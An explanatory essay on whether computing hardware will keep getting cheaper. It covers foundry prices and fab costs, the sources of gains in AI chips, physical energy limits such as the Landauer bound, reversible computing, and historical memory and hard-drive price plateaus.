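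TSMC faces little competition. In the second quarter of 2025 it had 70.3% of the market for contract chip manufacturing, and Samsung, in second place, had 7.3%. Demand for AI chips has given both companies more power to raise prices, according to *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* (Wang, 2026). The Japanese newcomer Rapidus hopes to undercut them at 2nm, but a rival cannot catch up quickly. Wei said that it takes five to seven years to develop a node, build the factories and reach high output.

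Prices are now rising even at nodes where the transistors haven't changed. TechNews' *台積電漲價！範圍將涵蓋所有先進製程，漲價原因則是因為這個* (2026) reported in June that TSMC would charge 5–10% more for every node from 7nm down. In July, *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026) relayed a report that TSMC would raise prices by up to 10% in 2027, and linked the increase to the cost of materials, machines and fabs outside Taiwan. By November, contract manufacturers were telling chip designers to expect increases of 10% to more than 20%, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). If density and yield stay the same, each increase raises the cost per transistor by the same percentage.

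### Can the world keep paying for better fabs?

Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip factory (fab) doubles every four years. Actual costs have risen more slowly, doubling in a little over six years. Gwern gives about $1.5 billion for a fab in 1998. Doubling every four years would have raised that to about $160 billion by 2025, compared with the $28 billion estimate for 2nm. Fabs differ in size, but a comparison at equal capacity gives a similar rate. Bajarin puts the cost of capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at $16 billion for 5nm, which entered mass production in 2020, and at $28–30 billion for 2nm.

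A fab's cost matters less than the cost of the chips it makes, as the journalist Philip Ross argued in 2003. A $100 billion fab would be a good investment if it made transistors cheaply enough to undercut a $10 billion fab, provided somebody could raise the money. During the 1990s, fabs roughly doubled the number of wafers they processed per hour, so their rising cost did not make wafers more expensive.

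Raising the money for new fabs could still become impossible. Rupp and Selberherr modelled this in *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law* (2011). Customers ultimately pay for fabs out of the world's income, so if fab costs grow faster than the world economy for long enough, the economy cannot support another generation. How soon that happens depends heavily on the growth rates. A $28 billion fab is about 0.02% of a world economy of roughly $117 trillion. If fab costs doubled every four years and the economy grew 5% a year, including inflation, one fab would cost 1% of world output in about 30 years. If fab costs doubled every six years instead, it would take about 56 years.

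For now, TSMC can easily afford new fabs. It plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, about a third of its revenue, and is building nearly 20 factories. But this investment depends on customers who will pay for small improvements. Bajarin argues that without AI, few buyers could have justified the cost of the newest nodes, and progress would have slowed drastically or paused. A long slump in AI spending could therefore stop improvements in manufacturing well before Rupp and Selberherr's limit.

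Progress also takes more research than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth of transistor counts, about 35% a year, with the research effort behind it, measured as companies' research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, and the productivity of each researcher fell by about 7% a year. Moore's law would have slowed much earlier if the industry hadn't kept increasing its research effort.

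Few companies could keep up. Gwern cites a count of 20 manufacturers at the 130nm node and only five at 22nm and 20nm. This concentration spreads the cost of research over more chips but leaves buyers with fewer suppliers.

### How chips improved anyway

Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its B300 of 2025, 16-bit speed per dollar grew about 22-fold. The number of transistors per chip rose from 15.3 billion to 208 billion while the price rose 5.5-fold, so a dollar bought 2.5 times as many transistors. The remaining factor of 8.7 came from doing more arithmetic with each transistor. Transistors per dollar grew about 11% a year and arithmetic per transistor about 27%, which compound to 41% yearly growth in speed per dollar.

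Nvidia's specifications show when that second gain arrived.

| Chip | Year | Transistors (billions) | 16-bit speed (trillions of operations per second) | Operations per second per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 19 | 1,200 |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 125 | 5,900 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 312 | 5,800 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 989 | 12,400 |
| B300 | 2025 | 208 | 2,250 | 10,800 |

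More than half of the gain came in a single year, when Nvidia introduced tensor cores with the V100. These circuits multiply whole grids of numbers at once. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy and area to fetch instructions and move numbers. A tensor core has far less of this overhead because it fetches one instruction for many multiplications. The H100's larger tensor cores doubled the figure again, and it has fallen slightly since then.

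Designers can switch from general to specialised circuits only once. Later designs can refine those circuits, or specialise further in one kind of AI model, but there is less overhead left to remove each time. Further specialisation is also risky, because a chip takes years to develop and AI researchers may have moved on to different methods by then.

Using shorter numbers can also make computing cheaper, but the remaining gains are limited. Going from 4 bits to 1 bit takes two halvings, so if each halving only doubles speed, the total gain is at most fourfold. Even that assumes AI models can work with such imprecise numbers.

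Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon so closely that they work almost as one chip. A lithography machine can print chips of up to about eight square centimetres, and the H100 is near this limit. The B300 combines two such pieces, and TSMC plans packages more than 14 times as large as the limit. Combining pieces puts more transistors in a package but does not make each transistor cheaper, because every piece still takes up wafer area.

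Packaging can also save money by letting manufacturers assemble a chip from smaller pieces. At the defect rate assumed earlier, a chip of eight square centimetres has a 45% yield, while pieces a quarter of that size have an 82% yield. A manufacturer that discards the bad pieces before assembly gets 1.8 times as much working silicon from each wafer. This too is mostly a one-time gain, since yield cannot exceed 100%.

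Stacking pieces could bring more lasting improvements. Hybrid bonding joins stacked pieces directly, without solder, and AMD already uses it to place extra memory on its processors. The shorter connections let data move faster and with less energy, which matters because the memory bandwidth a dollar buys has grown by only 8% a year. But Or-Bach regards AMD's product as only an early step, and thinks full 3D integration will require a new approach to chip architecture and more redundancy. A stack also works only if every layer does. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 89% of stacks work, but at 95% per layer, only 54% do. Packaging is also in short supply for now. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC's limited packaging capacity was holding back its customers' growth.

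### Profit margins as a reserve

In Bajarin's model, making a billion transistors costs $5.40 on a large 5nm AI chip and will cost about $11 at TSMC's coming 1.6nm node. Bajarin is more confident that costs are rising than in the exact figures. At the 5nm rate, the H100's 80 billion transistors cost about $430, less than 2% of the roughly $26,000 a buyer paid for the chip in 2025. Even if that silicon cost twice as much, raising the chip's price by less than 2% would cover the increase.

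The price of an accelerator therefore depends much more on memory, packaging and profit than on wafers. For example, TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, on a version of the same 5nm node as the H100, and they do no more 16-bit arithmetic per transistor. Yet the first Blackwell chip offered 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar. Nearly all of that gain must have come from a lower price per transistor, without a new node.

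Margins could fall further. The relation is:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs at about 75%, which means a chip sells for about four times its production cost. If competition reduced the margin to 50%, the price would halve, which equals about two years of progress at 40% a year. The margin could not stay at zero for long, because it also has to pay for designing the next chip.

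Chip manufacturers could also cut prices by accepting lower margins. TSMC's gross margin was 50.5% in the third quarter of 2014 (TSMC 2014) and 47.6% five years later (TSMC 2019). TSMC (2025) reported 59.5%, and the margin reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. If it fell from its latest level of 66.4% to the 2019 level while costs stayed the same, wafers would be 36% cheaper. However, part of the margin comes from running the factories at full capacity and would disappear if demand for chips fell. Memory makers have the most room to cut prices. Wei said their gross margin had reached 86%, a result of the memory shortage. At that margin, the price is seven times the cost of production.

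A halt in manufacturing progress would make other savings possible. Fab owners recover the cost of a factory quickly because new nodes soon make its equipment less valuable. If no better node arrived, they could keep using the same machines. Spreading the cost of a $28 billion fab over ten years instead of five would reduce it from $9,300 to $4,700 per wafer. Manufacturers also get better at making a product as they make more of it. Gwern expects these savings to run out soon if research stops. The arithmetic supports this, since doubling a fab's life takes only about 15% off a $30,000 wafer.

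If number formats shrank to a single bit and accelerator margins fell to 50%, computing would become eight times cheaper, enough to sustain 40% yearly growth for about six years without better transistors. Both assumptions are optimistic. Sellers are under no pressure to cut their margins while demand exceeds supply. Wei called that gap "very big", and prices are currently rising.

### Is Moore's law over?

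Brooks thinks Moore's law has ended after fifty years. He compares a digital signal to a pile of sand. The computer only has to detect whether there is a pile, so engineers could keep halving it without losing the message. In his comparison, the pile is now down to a single grain, which can't be halved.

The metaphor overstates how close manufacturers are to the smallest possible transistor. *The Node Is Nonsense* points out that most important features of a 7nm transistor are considerably larger than 7nm. At that node, a square millimetre holds about 100 million transistors, so each takes up a square about 100nm wide, or roughly 500 silicon atoms. Some layers inside a transistor are only a few atoms thick, but manufacturers still have room to pack transistors closer together or stack them. Denser chips may not be cheaper, though, and the reports on 2nm suggest that manufacturers will be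 limited by cost before they are limited by physics.

Bajarin thinks the trend has changed form. Buyers of AI systems now care about how much output they get per watt and per dollar of equipment, and will pay more per transistor if the whole system earns more. This is a convincing explanation of why companies still build better fabs, but a more valuable chip doesn't necessarily make computing cheaper. If customers buy chips from a new node because they save electricity or fit more computing power into a data center, manufacturing can keep advancing for years while the purchase price of a given amount of computing barely falls.

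Brooks also expects the end of regular shrinking to help unconventional designs. While ordinary processors doubled in performance every couple of years, these designs had little chance. The Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, which both grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, soon lost their advantages to conventional machines. GPUs were the great exception, because video games needed more speed than a standard processor could provide. If standard chips no longer improve quickly, a better design keeps its lead for longer, and investors have more reason to fund one. Tensor cores show how much a better design can gain, but design breakthroughs don't arrive on a schedule, so they are a much weaker basis for a twenty-year forecast than regular shrinking was.

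## How far could hardware improve before physics stops it?

Ordinary chips could probably become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100 of 2022 before reaching their physical limits, and unconventional designs might go further. But most of the known ways to achieve these gains save energy rather than money, and electricity is still a small part of what computing costs.

### The least energy a bit can cost

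Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. This follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. Entropy depends on how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, while an erased cell, which always holds 0, has only one. Erasing the bit therefore lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, and the surroundings must gain at least that much. Adding this entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes heat equal to T times the entropy:

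minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Nearly all digital logic erases information. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. When the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which.

An H100 draws 700 watts at its full speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 240 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the waste because each operation erases many bits. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) looks at single logic gates instead and puts the energy per switch at 1,000 to a million times the limit.

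Cooling a computer lowers the limit, which is proportional to temperature, but refrigeration uses at least as much energy as the lower limit saves. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that, at −269°C, uses about five times the physical minimum energy to flip. The limit is about 72 times lower there than at room temperature, but pumping the heat out with even an ideal refrigerator would multiply total energy use by 72. This would shrink the bit's claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips to 14,000-fold at best, since real refrigerators are much less efficient.

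### Why ordinary chips will stall well above the limit

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected estimates of where the energy goes in CMOS chips, the standard kind of digital silicon chip.

| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit operation, arithmetic only | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
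| Moving one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Fetching one bit from DRAM | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Fetching a single 16-bit number from memory takes more than 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. Better transistors would do little to reduce the energy used for fetching, because most of it goes into wires.

Charging and discharging a wire produces heat equal to its capacitance times the voltage squared. A centimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Making wires thinner or spacing them further apart can reduce capacitance, but thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal, and wider spacing makes the chip bigger. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor. Charging and discharging that much wire at 0.7 volts uses about 8,000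 times as much energy as the Landauer limit, even if the transistor itself uses none.

Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut switching energy by a factor of 49. But a transistor at room temperature needs about 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum for a working circuit, a transistor passes only about four times as much current when it is on as when it is off. Logic built from such poor switches would need so much error correction that the energy saving would disappear. Circuits also run more slowly at low voltage, so they leak current for longer during each operation. Ho and colleagues cite research on a multiplier circuit that used the least energy at about 0.2 volts.

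Thermal noise raises the energy requirement further, because a bit held in place by only kT ln 2 of energy would flip at random. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times that amount.

### The ceiling for conventional chips

To estimate the ceiling, Ho and colleagues drew values at random from plausible ranges for the voltage, the length and capacitance of wires, and the number of transistors that switch in each operation. The middle of the resulting distribution is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so they assumed a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. That gives a ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers, 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000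 times the H100's efficiency.

Chip makers have used little of this room since. Nvidia says that Rubin, the accelerator it began selling in 2026, does 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts its power draw at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, compared with about 1 kilowatt for the B200. Rubin therefore does at most 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, 1.6 times as many as the H100. That is an improvement of about 12% a year, and it leaves room for a further factor of about 130.

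Efficiency improved much faster before. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) already listed Meta's MTIA chip at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so the best 16-bit efficiency has barely improved in two years. Chips would reach the ceiling in about 14 years if efficiency grew 40% a year, but would take more than 40 years at 12%.

There may be more room for improvement on 4-bit numbers than the estimate suggests. Rubin does nearly nine times as many 4-bit as 16-bit operations, rather than 16 times as many, and falls short of the 4-bit ceiling by a factor of 240 to 310. Measuring efficiency per operation also leaves out some gains. Nvidia projects that a rack of Rubin chips will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a rack of GB200s on one particular language model. Part of such gains comes from faster memory and links between chips,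 since a processor still draws power while waiting for data.

### Electricity sets a minimum price

However cheap chips become, somebody has to pay for the power:

cost per FLOP ≥ price of electricity ÷ FLOP per joule

Sharma takes 10¹² FLOP per joule as a working figure for 2026, after allowing for cooling, data movement and idle circuits. At that efficiency, 10¹⁸ FLOP take a million joules, or 0.28 kilowatt-hours. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, this costs about 2 cents, and free chips would not lower it. At the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated, the same work would cost less than a hundredth of a cent. (An uploaded mind would face the same floor for as long as it ran.)

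The floor is still far below actual prices. At October 2026 rents, 10¹⁸ FLOP on an H100 running at peak speed cost about 76 cents. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 at full power for five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 purchase price in 2023.

With these figures, even free chips would make computing only 11 times cheaper. If price-performance kept growing by 40% a year while energy efficiency stayed the same, electricity would cost as much as the chips after about seven years, and further cuts in chip prices would then save less and less.

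If chip prices plateau, by contrast, better energy efficiency is a poor substitute for cheaper hardware. At $30,000 per chip, eliminating the chip's electricity use would lower the total cost by only 9%. Savings on cooling and power equipment would add to this, but a buyer would still have to pay for the chip.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could go below it. Landauer considered this but gave up on it because a record of every step would soon fill the memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts how his colleague Charles Bennett found a way around the problem in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forward, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns all the other bits to their starting values. This takes twice as long, but in 1989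 Bennett showed how to remove much of the delay by using slightly more memory.

Such a computer needs gates that can run backward. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves two unchanged, and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores all three bits to their original values.

Reversible logic saves little energy unless engineers also change how a chip charges its wires. An ordinary gate connects a wire directly to the power supply, and the rush of current heats the circuit. In an adiabatic circuit, the voltage rises and falls gradually, and most of the charge returns to the power supply as the voltage falls. The heat from each operation is then proportional to speed, so halving the chip's speed halves the energy wasted per operation.

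This favours using many slow chips. If N chips each do f operations a second, and each operation wastes energy c × f, then:

total speed = N × f

power = N × c × f²

total speed = √(power × N ÷ c)

Ten times as many reversible chips, each running at a tenth of the speed, do the same work with a tenth of the power. With total power fixed, computing speed therefore grows with the square root of the number of chips. Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, proved in *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) that no computer, classical or quantum, can beat this square-root relation when size is measured by mass instead of number of chips.

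But the extra chips cost money. Suppose a full-speed chip costs H and its lifetime electricity costs E. Doing the same work on N slower chips costs N × H + E ÷ N, which is lowest when N = √(E ÷ H). In the H100 example, E ÷ H is only 0.1, so slowing down makes computing more expensive. Replacing one full-speed chip with two half-speed chips would save $1,500 in electricity but add $30,000 in hardware. Spreading the work over ten chips would be the cheapest choice only if electricity cost 100 times as much as the chip. Reversible computing therefore makes sense if chips become extremely cheap. If prices plateau, it would do little for buyers, except those who could not get more electricity at any price.

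The measured energy savings are still small. Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded, tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Clarke explains in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that Vaire kept the logic simple, using only adders and shift registers. A 30% saving makes a chip about 1.4 times more energy-efficient, while the company is aiming for an AI processor that is nearly 4,000 times more efficient, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. Vaire's chief executive, Rodolfo Rosini, acknowledges in Works in Progress that reversible logic needs more complex circuits, which offset some of the savings.

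Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, measured larger savings with a chip that used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent conventional design. But the chip ran at 1 megahertz, about 1,800 times slower than the H100's clock, and it only sorted 64-pixel pictures of arrows by direction.

No one has yet scaled up adiabatic chips. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that made test chips, none of which led to a commercial product. He thinks the main obstacle was that the inductors, the coils that store the returned energy between cycles, lose too much of it. Superconducting inductors would lose far less, but a chip as powerful as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers of them.

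### Hanson's slowdown in steps

In *Slowing Computer Gains* (Overcoming Bias, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson expected reversible computing to be one of several changes that would each slow progress without ending it. Programmers already had to split programs among many processors, which made them harder to write. Within a decade or so, he expected, chip makers would have to build upwards in layers, and programmers would have to keep data close to the processor that used it. Between about 2030 and 2035, the energy per gate operation would reach the Landauer limit, and only reversible designs could lower it further. From then on, engineers would have to use part of each improvement to run gates more slowly.

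Hanson doubted that all this would slow progress by more than a factor of four over the next half century. At that rate, anything that 50 years of steady Moore's law could bring would probably take at most 200 years. He expected progress in brain emulation to slow by no more than about a factor of two, because a brain works in parallel and keeps its memory next to its processing.

These factors have large effects because growth compounds. Over 50 years, Moore's law would give a 33-million-fold gain. Slowing it by a factor of two would cut that gain to about 5,800-fold, and slowing it by a factor of four would cut it to 76-fold.

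So far, the shift to parallel computing has hurt AI very little. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications that can run side by side, and the price-performance of AI chips has kept doubling about every two years. Work that depends on memory has fared much worse, because the memory bandwidth a dollar buys doubles only every nine years, slightly beyond Hanson's factor of four. That is a reason to doubt his gentler forecast for emulations, since affordable hardware doesn't yet keep memory next to processing the way a brain does.

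Hanson's date for three-dimensional chips was about right for memory but too early for logic. Each Rubin package contains eight stacks of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware, while stacked transistors for logic still exist only in laboratories.

His date for reversible computing looks much too early. Even if gates now use only 1,000 times the Landauer limit, their energy use would have to fall by more than half every year to reach it by 2035. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, reaching the limit would take about 20 years, or 41 if gates now use a million times the limit. Conventional chips will probably never reach it, because noise and wires will stop them first. Engineers might still adopt adiabatic circuits before chips reach the limit, since these circuits also recover energy from wires, but only if electricity becomes a much larger share of the cost.

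### Stacks, light and analog circuits

Optimists about hardware point out that today's chips use their atoms inefficiently. If manufacturers made transistors ten times as dense as on the H100 and stacked 100 layers of them in a block measuring 30 × 30 × 4 millimetres, the block would hold 90 trillion transistors, more than 1,000 times as many as an H100. It would still have about two billion atoms per transistor, whereas DNA stores a bit in a few dozen atoms. Flash memory, which stores files on phones, already has more than 100 layers, so tall stacks are clearly possible.

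Heat would be a serious problem for such a block. At the H100's power per transistor, it would give off nearly 800 kilowatts. Even at the efficiency ceiling, it would give off 3.8 kilowatts, about twice as much as Rubin. Using most of the layers for memory would help, because memory cells switch much less often than logic.

Cost is a harder problem. A reader replied to Hanson's post that stacking transistors, unlike shrinking them, does not make them cheaper. If every layer needs its own processing, 100 layers cost about 100 times as much as one, so the cost per transistor stays about the same.

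Flash memory is an exception to the objection. DeBenedictis notes that its makers can multiply the number of layers without a proportional increase in the expensive lithography steps. The layers are nearly identical grids of memory cells, much more regular than logic, so one step can cut through many of them at once.

IBM announced a version for logic in June 2026, with transistors stacked and staggered within a single chip. It is nearly twice as dense as the 2nm chip IBM showed in 2021 and up to 70% more energy-efficient, according to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026). IBM thinks it could reach the market in about five years. It would make transistors cheaper only if a finished wafer cost less than twice as much.

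Optimists can reply that no law of physics makes patterned silicon expensive. Television screens carry detailed circuits over large areas at a tiny fraction of the price, and manufacturers might one day stamp fine patterns onto wafers instead of projecting them with light. This is a good reason to think much cheaper chips are possible, but it gives no indication of when they might arrive.

Optical links reduce the energy needed to move data. The energy to send a bit along a wire grows with the wire's length, whereas sending light through a kilometre of fibre takes little more energy than sending it through a metre. Sending a bit off a chip electrically takes 1 to 10 trillionths of a joule, more than a 16-bit operation takes on an H100, so optical links could save a lot of energy between chips. Within a chip, light cannot replace the shortest wires, because the infrared light in such links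 has a wavelength of more than 1,000 nanometres, several times the 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. Optical links do not make processors cheaper, but they can lower costs by keeping expensive processors from waiting for data.

In-memory computing is meant to avoid moving data at all. A digital accelerator repeatedly fetches a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from memory. An in-memory chip stores each weight in the circuit that multiplies by it. Raghav and colleagues built such a chip with analog circuits, in which voltages represent numbers. Each capacitor's size represents a weight, an input bit connects or disconnects the capacitor, and the charges add up by themselves. The chip classified more than 95% of the arrows correctly, compared with 98.65% for the software version. Most of the extra errors occurred when the two voltages it compared were almost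 equal.

Storing every weight in its own circuit takes a lot of silicon. The smallest capacitor on that chip covers 7.3 square micrometres, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 7.3 square metres, or about 100 wafers. The chip uses an old 130nm process, and a newer one could shrink that area considerably. The weights are also fixed at the factory, so the owner would have to buy new chips for every new model.

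## What happened when computing stopped getting cheaper before?

Prices can stop falling long before hardware reaches a physical limit. Memory got no cheaper from about 1993 to 1996, and then its price collapsed. Hard drive prices rose after floods in Thailand in 2011, and once they had come back down, they fell more slowly than before the floods. Memory became several times more expensive in 2025 and 2026, and rents for AI chips rose too. Surging demand explains most of the two memory shortages, but not the changes in hard drive prices.

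### The memory shortage of 1993

On July 4, 1993, an explosion wrecked a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, and killed one person. The plant made more than half the world's supply of an epoxy resin that manufacturers used in the plastic housings of chips. The Failure Knowledge Database's *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum* traces the accident to contamination in a drum of solvent.

Memory prices jumped at once. DRAM rose from an average of $39 a megabyte to $89 in four weeks on the spot market, according to a news report that Gwern reproduces. Spot buyers pay the going price instead of one agreed in advance. Most of the rise may have taken little more than a week. In July 1993 Tech Monitor reported that distributors wanted $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte module that had cost $33 early the week before. Large computer makers bought mostly under long-term contracts and expected to pay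 only about $30 more per machine. Small makers relied on the spot market and faced an extra $100 to $150 per machine.

There was never much of a resin shortage. Sumitomo had a one-month stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993). The market research firm Dataquest (1993) found that North American suppliers had enough resin for another 8 to 10 weeks and that producers in Japan, Europe and North America had spare capacity. Speculators bought up memory chips anyway. When Sumitomo resumed production about four months later, the industry's trade association announced that chip makers had avoided a shortage. The expectation of a shortage alone had driven up memory prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*.

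Yet memory stayed expensive for years. Gwern points to a long-run graph in which memory prices are flat from about 1993 to about 1997. Gwern suggests that the fire had lasting effects, but says its impact is hard to judge.

The shortage began before the fire, which counts against this explanation. Chip prices rose by as much as 30% within a few weeks in November 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip Price Hikes Give Boost to U.S. Firms*. The article attributes the increase to strong sales of cheap personal computers and a preliminary US ruling that South Korean firms were selling memory at unfairly low prices. PC Week's *DRAM Redux?* reported a DRAM shortage on June 28, 1993, six days before the explosion. Jim Handy, a memory analyst quoted by Gwern, thinks the fire turned a mild shortage into a severe one but did not determine how long it lasted. The industry had found plenty of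 substitutes for Sumitomo's resin within a week.

In a March 1995 briefing in Dataquest's *Memories Worldwide*, written during the shortage, Handy dated its start to the autumn of 1992 and estimated that supply had fallen nearly 20% short of demand in 1994. People were buying more computers, and each computer contained more memory, but Japanese manufacturers did not increase their investment until the end of 1993.

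A delayed chip made matters worse. Manufacturers were moving from 4-megabit to 16-megabit chips, and a production line that switched could make two to three times as many bits. But the version computer makers wanted, which delivered 16 bits at a time, was about 18 months late. Until it arrived, computer makers needed four old chips in place of each new one, and much of the industry's new equipment kept making the old chips.

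The fire therefore explains the jump in July 1993 but very little of the plateau. Demand, slow investment and a delayed chip would probably have kept memory expensive even without the fire.

High prices ended the shortage by paying for new factories. In March 1995, standard 4-megabit chips were selling for up to 60% more than contract prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Up Prices* (1995). Texas Instruments was expanding two plants and building another, Micron planned to spend $1.3 billion on a fourth plant, and Samsung was about to open a new factory. Dataquest expected the shortage to last through the end of 1996, but prices collapsed that year, and by January 1997 Samsung was cutting production during a glut, as Tech Monitor reported. Dataquest's analysts had described the "hidden" capacity that production lines would gain by switching to a new chip,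 but they expected the switch to take longer.

### Hard drives after the Thai floods

In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit a manufacturing hub with about a quarter of the world's hard drive production capacity. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December, but others stayed shut until March 2012. Worldwide shipments did not recover until September.

Gwern used his own shopping records to estimate that the floods had set back progress in storage prices by two years. In March 2011 he had paid $51 for a 1.5-terabyte drive. He expected storage to follow Kryder's law, which he took to mean that its price halves every year, so 3 terabytes should have cost about $50 a year later. They actually cost $200, which was four times what he expected, or two halvings behind.

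By August 2012 a 3-terabyte drive cost $150, or 20 gigabytes per dollar. Gwern then predicted future prices by assuming that the old rate of improvement would resume, without any extra progress to make up for lost time.

| Date | Predicted gigabytes per dollar | Actual gigabytes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 27 | 22 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23 |
| March 2014 | 54 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 |

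Between August 2012 and August 2014, the amount of storage a dollar bought grew by about 28% a year instead of doubling. In August 2014, a dollar bought only 12% more storage than it had in March 2011.

Part of the gap comes from an overly optimistic baseline. Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in bulk, paid an average of 11 cents a gigabyte in January 2009 and 6 cents in January 2011. A dollar bought about 35% more storage each year, so even before the floods, Backblaze's costs were falling much more slowly than Gwern's version of Kryder's law implies.

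Backblaze's record still shows a slowdown. The company's storage cost had fallen to 4 cents a gigabyte by September 2011. It rose as high as 6 cents after the floods and did not return to 4 cents until September 2013, although industry commentators had predicted a recovery within 3 to 12 months. From January 2015 to January 2017 the cost fell by 26%, so a dollar bought about 16% more storage each year, less than half the rate of improvement before the floods. If the earlier rate had continued from January 2011, a gigabyte would have cost about 1 cent in January 2017, instead of the roughly 3 cents Backblaze was paying.

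The lost factories explain why prices jumped, and perhaps why they stayed high for a year after shipments recovered, but they don't explain the slow progress in 2015 and 2016 well. Mergers may have contributed to that slow progress. The industry shrank from scores of manufacturers to three, and the two largest, Seagate and Western Digital, were absorbing big acquisitions when the floods came. Less competition lets companies charge more, but a higher margin raises the price only once. For mergers to make prices fall more slowly year after year, margins would have to keep growing, or the surviving companies would have to put less effort into improving their drives.

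Demand for drives was also weakening as people bought tablets instead of PCs. Weak demand normally lowers prices in the short run. Over several years it can have the opposite effect, because companies have less reason to develop larger drives and gain less experience making them.

The best evidence for a technical slowdown comes from comparing drives of different sizes. In 2011, 3-terabyte drives became cheaper per gigabyte than 2-terabyte drives within a few months. By 2017, 6-terabyte drives had been on sale for at least three years and still cost more per gigabyte than 4-terabyte drives. Storage had become cheaper mainly through larger drives, and this was no longer happening. Backblaze wondered whether customers had decided that 4 terabytes was enough, which would also have kept larger drives expensive. It is hard to separate weak demand from a technical slowdown, but either would have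 slowed progress even without the floods. The floods raised prices for about two years and made the slowdown harder to notice.

### How AI data centers made memory scarce

The latest memory shortage followed a glut. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Inventories returned to normal in 2024, and spot prices began rising sharply in May 2025.

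HBM is made of stacked DRAM, so it competes with ordinary memory for the same production capacity. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, and all three shifted production towards HBM as AI companies bought more accelerators. *AI Has a Memory Problem* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects that data centers will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. OpenAI alone reportedly made agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world production.

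By late 2026, data centers were also competing for ordinary memory. AI agents run many of their tools on conventional servers, which need DRAM but not HBM. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that manufacturers kept moving capacity from phones and PCs to servers. Phone makers struggled to get enough memory even though they were producing fewer phones.

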